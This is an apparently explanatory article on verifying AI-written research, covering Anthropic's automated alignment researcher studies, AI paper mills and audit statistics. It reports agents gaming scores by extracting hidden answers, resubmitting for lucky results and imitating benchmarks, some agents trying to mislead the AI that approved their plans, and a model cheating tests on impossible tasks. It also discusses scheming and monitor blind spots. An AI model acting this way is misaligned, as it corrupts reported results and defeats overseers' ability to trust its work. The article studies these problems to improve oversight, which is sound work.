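Xena also shows how a small slip can change a statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. The committee found this kind of error in the first Yang–Mills theorem.

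Checking a theorem's formal statement can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The author still considers the proof strong evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a mistake in one would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

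### Correct mathematics for sale

Machine checking makes a paper mill's mathematics much less likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the named author did any of the work. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes how such a business could operate. One AI system would pick out important open questions, a second would try to solve them, and a third would formalise the successful proofs to filter out errors. Even with a low success rate, the business would produce publishable papers and could sell their authorship.

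Dolores-Cuenca expected experts to call this impossible, but some considered it plausible within a few years and could not think of a way for journals to detect it. Reviewers check the proof, not whether the author bought it or understands it. An interview might help, but someone who is nervous or speaking a second language could struggle to explain their own theorem.

These papers would be generated but neither fabricated nor unsound. Other mathematicians could build on them safely, but the papers would damage hiring, promotion and grant decisions. This damage matters less inside an AI company, which knows its own system wrote a report and mainly needs to know whether the report is right.

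### An open research problem with a score

Few questions in AI safety can be answered with a formal proof, but some have answers that can be scored. Anthropic chose such a problem for its first experiment with automated alignment researchers, published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

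In the main task, a model learned to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak teacher supplied the training labels, some of them wrong. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60% and a student trained on correct labels scored 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean that the weakly taught student scored 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean that it scored 79.4%.

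Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. This is not a fair comparison of skill because the agents had far more working time, but a laboratory deciding how to spend its budget would care more about the result and the cost.

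The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some used patterns in the data that predicted the right answer without help from the teacher. Some trained many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to score best. Others extracted answers that the scoring service was supposed to hide. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

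The tricks make the 0.97 harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace but let the agents submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times. The researchers admit that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so the best score probably includes some luck. They chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game than their math and coding tasks.

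Tests in new settings gave mixed results. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they applied it badly, but even so, a method that scored highly on small models was not useful on a commercial one.

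Making the test harder would not have exposed every trick. In mathematics and coding, methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on the harder questions reserved for testing, so the researchers recommend trying each method on datasets the agents have never worked with.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used stricter tests. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, such as deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, the agents devised ways to train a small model to behave better. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and nobody told them that another benchmark existed.

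A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. This penalises a method that works on only some benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%.

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system froze the paper before any result existed, so the agent could not adjust its reasoning afterwards. Registering a study in advance serves the same purpose. A second AI read the code and blocked methods that broke the rules, and another compared the code with the paper.

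For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then ran further tests on whichever leading method for each problem did best on that benchmark. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also improved behaviour in almost all simulated conversations with an auditing tool called Petri, which is better evidence because nobody had used Petri to choose them.

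Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, but this compares the agents' best of many attempts with the average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only 20%. The researchers also could not test and improve their proposals. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine them.

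The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the AI that approved their plans; some did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported result.

Nobody knows how many attempts the monitoring missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. But Opus 4.8 also did the monitoring, so a trick that it does not identify as cheating could appear in its research and go unflagged.

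In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. The 65% is impressive, but it comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on. The researchers measured only the ten problems and did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Another version of the report has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

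### Claims that no test can settle

A benchmark can show that a model lies less often in certain situations, but a company that wants to release the model needs to know how it will behave in untested situations. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people misjudge in a consistent way.

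Most safety research combines crisp and fuzzy parts:

| Result | What someone can check directly | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that a training method has some property | Every step of the proof | Whether the property matters in real models |
| A method that makes a model more honest on a benchmark | The score, on hidden questions | Whether the benchmark measures honesty |
| An assessment that a new model is safe to release | The individual experiments | Whether they cover the real dangers, and how much they prove together |

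In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that this question matters a great deal and that there is a real chance of success. Carlsmith's intermediate goal is AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Attempts could fail because people can't evaluate the work, the AI sabotages it, or there is too little time or money. Carlsmith suggests starting with empirical research, where experiments give clearer feedback, and using it to make progress on the conceptual questions. Anthropic's two experiments fit this plan, and both deliberately used problems whose solutions could be scored.

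Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents may do useful empirical work, but think the plan can fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Someone eventually has to combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that estimate is too low, a company could release a dangerous model while believing it is safe.

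Other sciences often recover from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. With a sufficiently capable AI, researchers might discover the mistake only after the model is released, and retracting a paper would not undo harm the model had already done.

### How far the comparison with paper mills holds

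In both cases, reviewers mainly see work already selected for its ability to pass review. A paper mill keeps using the templates that journals accept. An AI company trains its models partly on people's approval, so the models learn to avoid the mistakes people notice. Suppose 100 reports contain an obvious flaw that reviewers catch 95% of the time, and another 100 contain a subtle flaw that they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers would miss five obvious flaws and 80 subtle ones. If the company then trains its model on the reviewers' decisions, the obvious flaws will become rarer, but the subtle ones may not.

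Another reason Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than human ones is that AI may make kinds of mistakes no person would. For example, an agent might give a file a name that tells the model under test what the test is for. A reviewer who has never seen a colleague do this may not think to check for it. Bowkis and colleagues support the argument with examples of AI errors, not a measured comparison of human and AI research. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. Such tasks encourage cheating, so the figure is weak evidence of how often AI would cheat in ordinary research.

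Reviewers are scarce in both cases too. Chen and colleagues say their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Carlisle needed three hours to check each clinical trial with patient records. At that rate, checking all 1,601 methods would take about 4,800 hours and cost $720,000 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid its human participants.

Both kinds of checker also have few confirmed bad cases to learn from. Fraud classifiers depend on papers already exposed as fraudulent, and Anthropic has only 39 confirmed cases from this study, mostly simple ones. Its researchers say the agents were not trying hard to evade detection. A monitor that performs well on those cases might do badly against a more determined agent.

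But an AI company can do things that no journal can. It has the complete logs, and access to logs greatly improved the AI auditor's accuracy in the Carnegie Mellon study. It can also rerun the experiment, or give the same agent a problem with a known answer and see what it does. If it finds a recurring fault, it can retrain the agent or stop using it, whereas a journal that catches a paper mill can only reject its papers.

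AI-written safety research also need not involve anyone who intends fraud. A paper mill's customer wants a publication whether or not the work is sound, while a safety team wants to know the truth and is worse off if it fools itself. The team has no reason to hide raw data from its own reviewers, so they can avoid much of the delay that lost files and unanswered letters cause in paper mill investigations. Market evidence is useless here, though, because nobody is selling anything. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewing AI also show that an agent can be dishonest even when the company has good intentions. A company under pressure to release a model may also be less eager to find faults than its safety team.

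### One model's mistakes in thousands of reports

Paper mills serve many customers and use many writers, but a company may use one model for all its research. If that model misunderstands a statistical test, the same error can appear in thousands of reports. This repetition can make the error easier to remove, because once someone notices it in one report, software can search the others for it, much as sleuths search for a known tortured phrase.

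An unnoticed error is dangerous because reports that share it will seem to confirm one another. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, a flaw in that theory could make them all wrong.

Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. Ten studies each have a 30% chance of clearing a scheming model, and always clear a safe one. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten clear a scheming model is 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000. If all ten clear the model, the probability that it is scheming falls to about one in 1.5 million.

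Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is wrong, in which case they would clear any model. The probability that they all clear a scheming model is then slightly above 5%, and the probability that a model is scheming after all ten clear it is about one in 180. Another 90 studies with the same assumption would hardly change that second probability, so one study that tests the assumption would be more useful.

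AI agents can easily converge on the same method. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the methods Anthropic's agents tried for reducing flattery used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own better answers. This convergence may have been sensible, since the agents had read the same literature and could see which methods scored well. But their hundreds of attempts provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent attempts would. Human researchers also follow fashions and share assumptions, but they don't all have the same training data.

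### Is checking easier than producing?

Optimists point out that people can often recognise a good solution that they could not have found. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. Formal mathematics is the extreme case, because a computer can check a proof that nobody was able to write. A company also doesn't need to check every method. If agents try 1,600 and the company uses ten, people can concentrate on those ten.

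This argument is strong for problems with a reliable score, but the time a check takes doesn't show how much it finds. A peer reviewer can finish a paper in an afternoon and still accept invented data. Checking only the winning methods also means checking the ones most likely to have won partly by luck or by exploiting the score, so a quick reading isn't enough and someone has to test them on new data.

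Checking a judgement such as whether a model is safe may be nearly as hard as doing the research. The reviewer has to think of dangers that the report omits and decide whether its experiments would have revealed them. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest also training the agents to make their work understandable.

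Dividing a hard judgement into easier ones might preserve the advantage of checking. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person only has to settle one small point. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Experts will still disagree on some of the small points, such as how relevant an experiment on a simplified model is to a real one. Someone also has to combine the answers, and shared assumptions cause problems at that step.

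The other main approach is to train agents on tasks people can mark reliably and hope the skill carries over. An agent might practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests before designing a new one. But unless people can tell whether the new test is good, they won't know whether the skill carried over.

Experiments could show how far the optimists are right. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a suitable design. Reviewers all get the same AI-generated paper and its code, and have an hour to find as many of the paper's 36 planted errors as they can. Some also get an AI agent that helps them audit the work. Repeating the experiment with safety assessments instead of an ordinary machine learning paper would measure what reviewers miss and how long they take.

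### A worked example with 1,000 reports

Suppose an AI company's agents write 1,000 safety reports, and 50 of them have a flaw serious enough to change the conclusion. A screening tool has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 96%, the values from the cancer classifier's first test. The second column shows the results if sensitivity is only 50%. The detectors of generated tables and figures lost at least that much on output from a new generator, so 50% is not a pessimistic assumption.

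| | Sensitivity 87% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports flagged | 43 or 44 | 25 |
| Flawed reports missed | 6 or 7 | 25 |
| Sound reports flagged | 38 | 38 |
| Flags that are right | 53% | 40% |
| Flawed reports among those not flagged | 0.7% | 2.7% |

In the first case, reviewers have to investigate about 82 reports, which is manageable. In the second, the tool is worse, but reviewers have only 63 reports to investigate. If a new model's mistakes are harder to detect, the number of flags will fall, and the company may conclude that its research has improved. STM's count of intercepted manuscripts is ambiguous in the same way.

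The company can't tell from the flags alone which column applies. Investigating every flag would show how many were right, but not how many flawed reports the tool missed.

### What a random audit adds

To find out, the company could choose reports at random and have people examine them thoroughly, whether or not the tool flagged them. If the auditors check *n* reports and find no flaws, they can be 95% confident that the share of flawed reports is below:

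Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The limit is about 3% for 100 clean reports, and the auditors would need about 300 to lower it to 1%. Auditing 100 reports at three hours each would take 300 hours and cost $45,000 at Anthropic's rate for human researchers.

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every flaw they encounter. If they recognise only some, a clean audit means much less:

| Share of flaws the auditors recognise | Upper limit after 100 clean reports | Chance of a clean audit if 5% of reports are flawed |
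|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | Less than 1% |
| 50% | 6% | 8% |
| 10% | 30% | About 60% |

In the last row, the audit would probably find nothing even though 50 of the 1,000 reports were flawed. A larger sample would not necessarily help. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly include a mistake that occurs in 200 reports, but auditors who share the assumption behind the mistake will overlook it every time. Adding auditors who work differently, such as specialists from another field or a model from another company, would make more sense.

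The company can also measure how well its auditors perform. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI to hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. They also propose using research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, so the organisers know the outcome but the agents can't. These projects would test harder judgements than planted errors usually can, such as whether a promising result would hold up.

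Even a reliable upper limit of 3% may be too high for a decision about releasing a model. If the decision depends on 20 reports all being right, and each has an independent 3% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is 46%. The company should therefore have people check those 20 in full, which includes checking the logs and repeating the main experiments, and use random audits for the other 980.
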